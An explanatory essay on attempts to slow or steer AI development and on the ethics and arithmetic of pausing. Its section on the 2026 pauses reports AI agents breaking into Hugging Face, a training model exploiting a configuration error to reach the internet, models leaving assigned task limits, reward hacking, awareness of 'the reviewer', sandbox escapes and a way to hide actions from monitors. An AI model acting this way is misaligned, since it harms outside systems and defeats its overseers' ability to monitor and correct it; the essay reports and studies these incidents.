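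*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* estimates that most global pauses last about 50 years, which is more encouraging for people who want a ten-year pause than for those who want a permanent ban. Its author thinks a long pause would partly sustain itself, because money and talented people would move to other industries and algorithms would improve more slowly. But most proposals for banning superintelligence would end the ban once scientists know how to build it safely, and diplomats have little experience with such conditions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examined major arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and found none that specified what conditions would end the whole agreement. The treaties mostly set out what happens when one country wants to leave.

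## What efforts to slow or steer AI have achieved so far

In the six months after the pause letter of March 2023, no company released a model that clearly surpassed GPT-4. This lull would probably have happened without the letter, because the next models took a long time to build. Google said in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and Epoch AI later estimated that the largest version took more computing power than GPT-4. Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he was correcting an early draft of the letter that had misstated his company's plans.

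Nobody can rerun the past few years to find the counterfactual effect of such efforts, but rough estimates are possible for some of them.

### After the pause letter

No leading laboratory accepted the pause, and no government imposed one. Musk signed the letter about two weeks after registering his own AI company, xAI. Epoch's capabilities index combines many tests into one score, and Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* calculates that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before.

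The letter may have had more effect on politics. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In October President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. In November Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test advanced models.

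It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. ChatGPT had already made AI a common topic of conversation, and the European Union had proposed its AI Act in 2021. The letter probably made politicians pay attention somewhat sooner. Some of the results didn't last. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

The British institute did last, and in August 2026 it reported that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists this among the incidents that led the company to change its procedures. If the letter helped to create the institute, it deserves a small share of the credit for those changes.

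### California's veto and the laws that followed

California nearly passed a much stronger measure, SB 1047, which its legislature approved in August 2024. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026. The state could have sued developers over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

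Exactly a year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, follow those plans, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

These laws affect the conditions of AI development more than its speed. SB 53 doesn't make developers wait for permission, and its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Several companies had published safety plans before the law required them. SB 53 makes it harder for a company to break its plan in secret, but the company can still change the plan if it publishes the new version and explains why. Anthropic had promised to stop training powerful models if their abilities exceeded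 its capacity to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, as noted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Opponents have treated even mild state laws as a serious threat. In 2025 some Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. These efforts suggest that opponents expected the laws to have some effect, though they may have been worried about stricter laws still to come.

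### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, two years to the day after Newsom's veto, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, by then part of SpaceX. The one-page text commits each company to four steps, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and other law firms have summarised:

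- Monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats.
- Give an internal team the job of checking that the monitoring works.
- Hire an external auditor to assess it independently.
- Have a committee of the board review the findings.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the text allows that the steps might later become law. None of the four steps limits how fast a company may develop AI.

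The companies met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will aim to meet by the same date. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, the law would have required companies to hire an independent auditor from the start of 2026. The veto seems to have delayed outside auditing by about a year, and the companies can still abandon the voluntary audits.

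On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements allowing four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models could work against their developers without anyone noticing. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from them, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable.

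The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's 12 September promise to match Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the accord and doesn't mention the earlier promise. If the accord gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet, it may have weakened outside scrutiny at OpenAI while introducing it at other companies.

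Congress could replace the accord with something stricter. Democrats won both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But voters who resent data centres for raising their electricity bills may have no opinion about superintelligence. Trump could also veto a bill he disliked.

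### Chip controls and talks with China

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Officials wanted to preserve an American advantage rather than make AI safer, but the restrictions are the most forceful government attempt so far to change how fast anyone develops AI.

Chinese developers say the export controls hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on shipments of advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. DeepSeek nevertheless trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened just enough to comply with the first rules. Washington banned the H800 a year after those rules took effect, but Chinese companies had already bought many of them, so the controls probably had less effect in their first years than they do now.

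The estimates from 80,000 Hours and ChinaTalk imply that each doubling of computing power would shorten Chinese companies' lag by about a month and a half, after allowing for what they learn from American models. If they would have had twice as much computing power without the controls, the controls account for about a month and a half of the lag; if they would have had four times as much, the controls account for a little over three months. The controls could account for the whole six and a half months only if China would otherwise have had as much computing power as the United States, which is unlikely because American companies also spend far more on data centres.

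A delay of two or three months is plausible, but only for China. American companies at the frontier face no delay, and may benefit slightly if they get chips that would have gone to China.

The controls also have gaps. Lau and colleagues describe allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, helped supply restricted chips to China. In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China a better chip, the H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s as they tried to build their own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thinks they are probably many years behind, but if he is wrong, the controls may eventually leave China with a chip industry that Washington can't restrict. A few days before Bessent's remarks, the Commerce Department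 had tightened the rules again, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in other countries.

Diplomacy has produced less so far. In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two sides would meet by November. They use different terms in the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), where the White House refers to "SI" and China refers to "AI".

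Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The agreement also concerns how armies use AI, not how fast companies develop it. Bessent said it would not affect competition between the two countries, and Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

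The incident channel could still prove useful. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. The governments could also use the channel to share evidence of dangerous behaviour, though neither use would amount to a slowdown.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have done more than governments to interrupt AI development. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI announced on 18 August that the pause had lasted two weeks and affected the latest models it intended to release.

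OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned run until 28 August, restarting it after setting stricter security requirements, and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. OpenAI also delayed its new model, Astra, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models because of such concerns.

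Another stoppage followed almost at once. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

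OpenAI also shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Withholding a model from customers protects them from it, but doesn't by itself prevent the company from using it to build the next one. But by early December, OpenAI was offering Astra to more developers and businesses, along with Sol 6.2 (The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026).

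Anthropic was slower to say that it had paused any work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI's August announcement came days after Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were good enough to continue. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and that some of that training had not resumed. It had also suspended outside tests of those models' hacking ability.

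It had also interrupted its work earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview, a model that had started adding remarks addressed to "the reviewer" even when nobody had mentioned one. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month because its staff were creating tasks faster than they could check them. More than a tenth of the tasks had problems, such as letting a model earn its reward by cheating.

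### What the companies did with the time

The 2026 pauses provide some examples of how going slower can produce more care, which critics say supporters of a pause never explain. During its 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company used, escaped from their restricted environments and reached the internet. Engineers repaired the flaws before training resumed. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

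To find out what its checks had prevented, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating, then put it in simulations that resembled that summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated environment and attacked other simulated systems. It was also willing to give advice on building biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. The same model behaved better before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

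The experiment comes close to testing what difference the checks made, but it probably exaggerates their benefit. It concentrated on faulty tasks, whereas without the checks Anthropic would have trained its models on a mixture of sound and faulty ones. Anthropic also designed the experiment and judged the results. It acknowledges that its checks were imperfect and that the remaining faults may have contributed to the summer's incidents.

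OpenAI's results are harder to attribute to a pause. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, its older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI attributes Astra's behaviour to several long-running projects, so the two extra weeks may have had little to do with it.

People who want to slow AI deserve only part of the credit for these pauses. A company whose agents have just broken into another business has ordinary reasons to stop and repair its defences, and both companies were also expecting to sell shares to the public. But OpenAI judged Astra against a written threshold for dangerous hacking ability, and people worried about catastrophic risk had spent years urging companies to adopt such thresholds. Openness also helped, since Anthropic says it began the investigation that uncovered its own incidents because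 OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

### How much time the pauses bought

The best score on Epoch's capabilities index rises by about 15 points a year. For comparison, GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months later, are 17 points apart. At 15 points a year, a two-week delay that stopped all progress at the frontier would hold the best score back by about 0.6 points (15 × 14/365).

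OpenAI hasn't said exactly when it put its largest run on hold. It found out on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, so if the attack prompted the hold, the hold lasted at most 39 days.

| Delay | Length | Effect if all progress stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.5 points |
| OpenAI's summer pause | 14 days | 0.6 points |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | At most 39 days | 1.6 points |
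| The pause requested in the 2023 letter | 6 months | 7.5 points |
| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 1 to 2 years | 15 to 30 points |

The summer pause is too short to show up in Epoch's index, where the score for one older model, OpenAI's o1, differs by 0.4 points between two editions of the tables. The period Amodei proposes is 26 to 52 times as long as that pause.

Even the small figures are too high, because OpenAI continued smaller training runs and other research while its largest run was on hold. The hold was slightly shorter than the six-week postponement in Lifland's model, so by his estimate it delayed dangerous capabilities by two or three days at most, or about a tenth of a point.

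Rivals reduce the effect further. Suppose that one company leads by a month and stops for a year, while its nearest rival continues at the usual pace. The rival catches up after a month and then advances the frontier at that same pace. The pause therefore delays the frontier by one month, or a little over one point, and the other eleven months affect only the company that paused. In general, the delay equals the length of the pause or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter.

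Actual leads seem to be about that short. When Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, revised its index on 7 September, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place with 53 points (on a different scale from Epoch's). Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 fifteen days later, and by the end of the month it led with 58. A pause by either company alone would have slowed the frontier by a few weeks at most, however long the pause lasted.

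A pause by all American companies would have a longer effect. At the current gap, Chinese companies would catch up in about six and a half months, and the frontier would then be roughly eight points below its usual trend. Progress might stay slow for a while after that, because Chinese developers would have less computing power and no leader to copy.

These calculations measure speed, but a short pause can still be worthwhile for other reasons. If engineers fix a flaw that would have let agents escape, the pause was useful even if it lasted only 11 days. The fix makes the company's own systems safer, whether or not it delays rivals. But it doesn't protect anyone from a competitor's agents, and the time gained is far too short for the research that Amodei and Lifland have in mind.

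### Did worry about AI speed it up?

Some critics argue that people who feared AI have done more to speed it up than to slow it down. By telling everyone that superintelligence was possible and would be immensely powerful, they attracted ambitious people and money to the field. If they brought transformative AI forward by even one year, that is 26 times the delay from stopping all progress for two weeks.

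There is good evidence that people worried about AI helped found the leading laboratories. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by the institute that later became MIRI. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers. Musk and Altman had both publicly recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which warns of catastrophe, before they co-founded OpenAI in 2015. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai", though he may have said this partly to provoke a prominent opponent.

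People concerned about AI risk also funded companies developing advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI risk, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with the stated aim of making AI safer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he wanted to reduce the risk of catastrophe, led the next round, of $580 million. Anthropic would have had a much harder start without these investors.

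But much of the field developed without them. Google started its own deep-learning group in 2011, and its researchers invented the transformer. Meta built large models under a chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who dismissed fears of extinction. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese investment fund. The early grants were also small compared with later investments. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, more than 30 times Open Philanthropy's grant, although early money can matter more because it keeps an organisation alive until large investors arrive.

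In the earlier model of laboratories searching for the same breakthrough, the disagreement depends on how much OpenAI and Anthropic added to the total research effort. If there would have been three equal laboratories without the worriers, and OpenAI and Anthropic made five, the expected wait for the breakthrough would fall by 40 per cent, for example from ten years to six. But if the same researchers would otherwise have worked just as hard at Google, the total effort and the expected wait would be unchanged. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, left Google to join. The truth is probably between these cases, since a new company gave people like him more freedom and raised money that Google might not have spent.

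OpenAI probably sped up the commercial race. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but was reluctant to release it to the public and hurried to do so only after ChatGPT succeeded. Safety research contributed to that success. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had developed a method of training models on human preferences, partly as a step towards controlling more powerful systems, and the method also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. Any company that wanted to sell chatbots would have had a strong reason to invent something similar, so the acceleration may have been a matter of months.

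A related accusation is that campaigners who persuade governments that AI is dangerous also persuade them that it is worth having first. The task force that Trump created in October is meant to report on AI's risks, but Crowell & Moring note that its purpose includes ensuring that the United States "continues to lead the World". Governments had other reasons to race, though. China published its plan to lead the world in AI in July 2017, two months after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player of the board game Go. If early worries about AI helped DeepMind to get its start, they may also have contributed, very indirectly, to China's ambitions.

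In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". Since it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made the email public. Fear of AI alone doesn't explain why someone would build it, but Altman also believed its development was inevitable, and the two together gave him a reason to start a laboratory. Someone with the same fear who thought people could slow AI down would have had a reason to try that instead.

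## Is a small chance of success reason enough to try?

Whether a small chance of success is worth taking depends on how much success would be worth and on what we would give up or damage by trying. Altman's "almost definitely not" left some chance that people could stop AI. People who call the effort hubris often ignore that chance and argue that we shouldn't try to change AI's course because we probably can't.

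### The Idle Argument

Cicero set out an extreme version of this reasoning in *On Fate* in 44 BC. If fate has decided that you will recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If fate has decided that you won't, you won't recover either way. Fate has decided one or the other, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Ancient philosophers called this the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero points out that the argument is no stronger or weaker if we leave out the word "fate" and say only that one of the two outcomes has always been going to happen.

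Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed that fate determines everything, but he still rejected the argument. He distinguished simple facts, which hold whatever a person does, from complex ones, which depend on other events. Socrates may be fated to die on a certain day whatever he does, but Laius can't have a son called Oedipus without sleeping with a woman. When a fact is complex, fate fixes the means along with the end. If a patient is fated to recover because a doctor treats him, he is also fated to call the doctor, and it is false that he would have recovered anyway.

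This reply proves that effort can matter even if everything has a cause, but not that doctors cure anyone, and some diseases take the same course with or without treatment. We can't determine by logic whether the arrival of transformative AI is a simple fact, like the death of Socrates, which would happen whatever he did, or a complex one, like the birth of Oedipus, which depended on what his parents did. Mechanize's founders treat full automation as a simple fact and its date as a complex one.

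Carneades, a later head of Plato's Academy, objected to Chrysippus that if earlier causes settle everything, including whether someone calls the doctor, then nothing is in our power. Carneades was sure that some things are in our power, so he denied that fate settles everything. His objection matters to the debate about free will, but it doesn't help someone who thinks campaigns about AI are pointless, because if nothing is in anyone's power, accelerationists have no more choice about what they do than the campaigners they criticise.

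Hardly anyone now defends the Idle Argument as Cicero stated it, but people often use a version with probabilities. Suppose that of every 100 people with some illness, 90 recover without a doctor, 5 die despite seeing one, and 5 live only because they saw one. A patient can truthfully say that a doctor will probably make no difference. He would still be foolish not to see one, unless the doctor were very expensive or the treatment dangerous.

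### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

Someone may think that people together could change AI's course and still doubt that her own choice matters. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such doubts in a 1975 paper, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) retells one of his examples, a job in a chemical weapons laboratory that another scientist will take if you turn it down.

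Glover distinguished acts that make no difference from acts that make a very small one, and he used an example to show that small differences count. He imagined 100 bandits arriving in a village where 100 people are about to eat 100 beans each. If each bandit takes one villager's lunch, each has clearly left somebody hungry. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager would notice what any single bandit did, but the villagers end up just as hungry. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Glover concluded that we should count each bandit's fraction of the harm, which here is 100 beans, or one lunch. Derek Parfit argued similarly in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

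In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argued that many of these cases contain a hidden trigger. Suppose a shop orders another N chickens each time it has sold N. One purchase in N then triggers an order for N more, and the others have no effect on the order. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) gives the expected effect of buying a chicken as 1/N × N, or one chicken. Letters to a politician might work the same way. If her office reviews a bill after every 5,000 letters, each letter has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a review.

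Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, disputes this use of expected consequences. A shop that already throws away unsold chickens may not notice one customer more or less, so the chance that one purchase triggers an order can be far below 1/N. Likewise, one more letter could hardly have changed the Senate's 99-to-1 vote on state AI laws, but it might matter to an evenly split committee. Kagan's calculation is therefore reliable only when people don't know how close they are to the threshold and have no reason to think it is far away. Nefsky, in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, instead argues that someone can help to bring about a result even if her own act doesn't change whether it happens.

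None of these replies fully answers the weapons scientist, whose place someone else is waiting to take. But he often exaggerates when he claims to make no difference. Suppose an engineer would bring a breakthrough forward by ten days, and the next-best candidate by eight. If the engineer refuses the job, the employer seems to lose only two days. But the candidate may have to leave another AI company, which then has to replace her, and so on until someone joins from outside the field. If that newcomer contributes three days, the field has lost seven. If no newcomer is good enough, it has lost all ten. The enormous pay that companies offer leading researchers suggests that good replacements are scarce.

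Being replaceable excuses someone from blame for a result only if the replacement would have produced it as soon and with as little care. It also takes away credit, so an engineer who says that AI would have arrived without him can't also claim to have sped up the cures it brings. Similarly, a company can't defend itself by saying both that someone else would build AI anyway and that the company will build it more safely. The second claim may be a good reason to take part, but it depends on the company making a difference.

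Some objections to a job don't concern its results. Most people would condemn a hired killer even if another killer was ready to take the contract. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a harder case, in which a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Nineteen more villagers would die if Jim refused, whereas the weapons scientist's refusal would neither save nor harm anyone. If the scientist thinks the work is wrong in itself, he has no reason to do it just because someone else would.

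The excuse that "someone else will build it" is weakest when every laboratory uses it. It is an objection to one company stopping alone, and it has much less force against a law or treaty that binds the others too.

### What one chance in a thousand is worth

Suppose that a campaign for stricter AI rules has 1 chance in 1,000 of succeeding, and that success would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, say from 10 per cent to 9. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the expected number of lives saved is

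0.001 × 0.01 × 8,200,000,000 = 82,000.

The campaign will almost certainly save nobody, but it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving everybody. The figure of 82,000 people saved is the average of those two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Whether that average is large enough depends on what else the money could do. Suppose the campaign costs $10 million. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best malaria programmes save a life for very roughly $5,000, so the same money could save about 2,000 people. If nothing else mattered, the campaign would be the better choice if its chance of success were above about 1 in 41,000. But the malaria estimate depends on trials that counted deaths, whereas nobody has measured the campaign's chance of success. If that chance is 1 in a million, the campaign's expected benefit is only 82 lives, and the money should go to the malaria programmes.

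The campaign might also backfire. If it has a 0.6 in 1,000 chance of raising the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the net chance of doing good is 0.4 in 1,000, and the expected benefit falls to 32,800 lives, which is still a lot. But if the chance of backfiring is 1.4 in 1,000, the expected result is a loss of 32,800 lives, and nobody can estimate political chances to within a few parts in 10,000.

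Trying to slow AI could plausibly backfire. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists many ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse another when they need it. An exemption for national security could move AI research from companies into secret military programmes. Governments might build a powerful apparatus to enforce the pause and keep that apparatus afterwards. Bostrom also mentions possible side benefits, such as more money for safety research from people who would rather fund it than pause. People still dispute whether past worries about AI sped up its development.

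### Not knowing whether an effort will help

If nobody can tell whether an effort will do more harm than good, people may be what philosophers call "clueless" about its effects. James Lenman's 2000 paper *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* made the problem well known. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman's life. Nobody then could have known that Hitler would be among her descendants. Almost any act can affect who meets whom and therefore who is born, and the effects spread for as long as there are people. Lenman concluded that the consequences anyone can foresee are too small a part of the total to be a good basis for deciding what is right.

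Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many of these unknown effects shouldn't trouble us. Helping a stranger across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might leaving her on the kerb. We have no more reason to expect a tyrant from one than from the other, so the possibilities cancel out. She thought the harder cases were those where we have particular reasons to expect good effects, particular reasons to expect bad ones, and no obvious way to weigh them. In those cases we can't just assume that the effects balance.

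The campaign to slow or steer AI belongs with Greaves's harder cases. A pause might give researchers time to find a dangerous flaw, or it might let a careless rival take the lead. Both depend on facts about laboratories and governments that people can partly investigate. Hayek thought planners lacked knowledge that was scattered among other people, but some of the knowledge needed to judge a pause may not exist anywhere.

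Suppose we know only that the campaign's chance of backfiring is between 0.5 and 1.5 in 1,000. Its expected effect then ranges from 41,000 lives saved to 41,000 lives lost. This is a serious reason not to run the campaign, but it isn't a reason to think that doing nothing is safe. If the campaign would in fact save 41,000 lives in expectation, a person who stays at home out of caution gives up the chance to save them.

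It may be better to find out more first. Suppose the chance of backfiring is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 in 1,000, and a study could establish which. Campaigning without the study would save no lives on balance, in expectation. Waiting for the study, and campaigning only if it finds the lower chance, would save an expected 20,500 lives, provided the delay doesn't ruin the campaign's chances. Real studies are less conclusive, but the example shows why uncertainty can be a reason to make a different effort, such as testing AI systems or preparing for a pause, rather than no effort.

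### When the probability is tiny

Some people accept the arithmetic but don't think anyone should act on it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom have discussed a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger without a weapon asks for your wallet and promises to bring you an astronomical reward tomorrow. However unlikely you think he is to keep his promise, he can offer a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Someone who always follows expected value therefore seems open to exploitation by anyone who promises a large enough reward.

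The figure of 82,000 lives is partly protected against this because it counts only people now alive, which caps the stakes at 8.2 billion lives. That cap disappears when campaigners count future generations. If the future could contain 10²³ people, a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of preventing extinction is worth 100,000 expected lives. A campaigner could then justify almost any project by claiming that it might very slightly reduce the risk of extinction.

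Parfit explained why the simple defence of ignoring all chances below some level is dangerous. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear reactors, each with 100 critical parts, and each part has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster each day. An engineer who ignored one-in-a-million chances would do nothing about any of these risks. But the country runs 10,000 of them every day, so it can expect a disaster about every 100 days.

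Campaigns add up in the same way. If 1,000 independent campaigns each have 1 chance in 1,000 of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Anyone who dismissed each campaign separately would give up that chance. But while reactor designers who make many parts slightly safer will see fewer accidents over the years, humanity can go extinct only once. Even all 1,000 campaigns together would lower the risk of extinction by only about one percentage point, and people would probably never know whether that had saved them.

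It seems reasonable to treat small probabilities differently according to where they come from. The reactor engineer gets hers from tests of many similar parts. The mugger gives his victim no evidence, and can raise the reward without making his story any more believable. Estimates about AI fall between these two. A campaigner can point to laws that passed and safety failures that researchers found, but an estimate like 1 in 1,000 is still mostly judgement. If she would have given the same estimate for a cause with a tenth of the stakes, she is at least not adjusting her numbers to make the bet look worthwhile, as the mugger does.

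### The price of a year

These calculations leave out the people who would die during a delay. About 60 million people die every year, or 0.73 per cent of those now alive. If advanced AI would prevent all these deaths, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to save as many people now alive as would die because of it.

Suppose the campaign in the earlier example can reduce the risk by one percentage point only by delaying AI for a year. Success would save an expected 82 million people from extinction, but 60 million others would die because of the delay. A 1-in-1,000 chance of success would therefore save an expected 22,000 lives rather than 82,000, before allowing for backfires. If the same reduction required a two-year delay, the campaign would do more harm than good by this count.

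Longer delays need larger reductions in risk. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. If it would otherwise arrive in 2030, the delay would have to reduce the risk by about 7 percentage points to break even. People who put the risk at 2 per cent could not accept that trade, because even removing the risk entirely wouldn't make up for the deaths during the delay. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent might accept it easily. A two-week delay needs a reduction of only 0.03 points, though that equals about 2.3 million deaths.

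The assumption that AI would end all deaths favors the case for speed. Even a perfect drug has to go through trials and reach the people who need it, and no drug stops wars or road accidents. Suppose instead that AI gave each person who would have died this year another ten years of ordinary life, or 600 million extra years in total. Extinction would take roughly 40 years from each of 8.2 billion people, or 328 billion years in total, so the break-even reduction would fall to about 0.2 points.

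Bostrom's 2026 paper makes the case for speed in more detail. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will soon die without it. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that with superintelligence they could live about 1,400 years, because their yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the choice is to launch superintelligence immediately or never, and the chance that it kills everyone is x, launching gives people longer lives on average when

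(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent.

This startling figure applies only to a choice between now and never. A patient who would accept a 90 per cent risk of dying in surgery today should still wait a month if a better surgeon is coming. Bostrom therefore goes on to examine how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Leaving out his refinements, the rule is to keep waiting as long as

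k × P > m × (1 − P).

Here P is the current chance of catastrophe, k is the rate at which research is shrinking it, and m is the yearly death rate. The left side is the risk that waiting removes. The right side is the share of people who die while waiting but would have survived a launch. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the rule gives the following waits:

| How fast research reduces the risk | Best wait if 2.5% of people die each year | Best wait if 0.73% die each year |
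|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | None | None |
| 10% a year | 5 months | 11 years |
| 30% a year | 3 years | 6½ years |
| 99% a year | 9 months | 1 year |

As Bostrom found, the best wait is short both when research is very fast, because the danger is soon gone, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. But his model uses the higher death rate, which assumes 40 years of remaining life and the same risk of death for everyone, so a child is as likely to die this year as her grandmother. That implies about 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. The lower rate is more accurate for a delay of a few years. It becomes too low for longer delays, because the people now alive will grow old, so 11 years is probably an overestimate.

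Bostrom's refinements include a preference for earlier benefits and an aversion to gambling with one's life, and he still concludes that the best delays are mostly short. He assumes, plausibly, that safety research will progress fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. In many of the cases he considers, he therefore recommends developing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth." This plan also requires a company to stop when it has a finished system and its rivals are close behind.

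The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one, so Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst-off usually favours launching sooner. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, but that selfish actors should be willing to accept more. If that is right, a developer's willingness to take a risk is poor evidence that everyone else should accept it.

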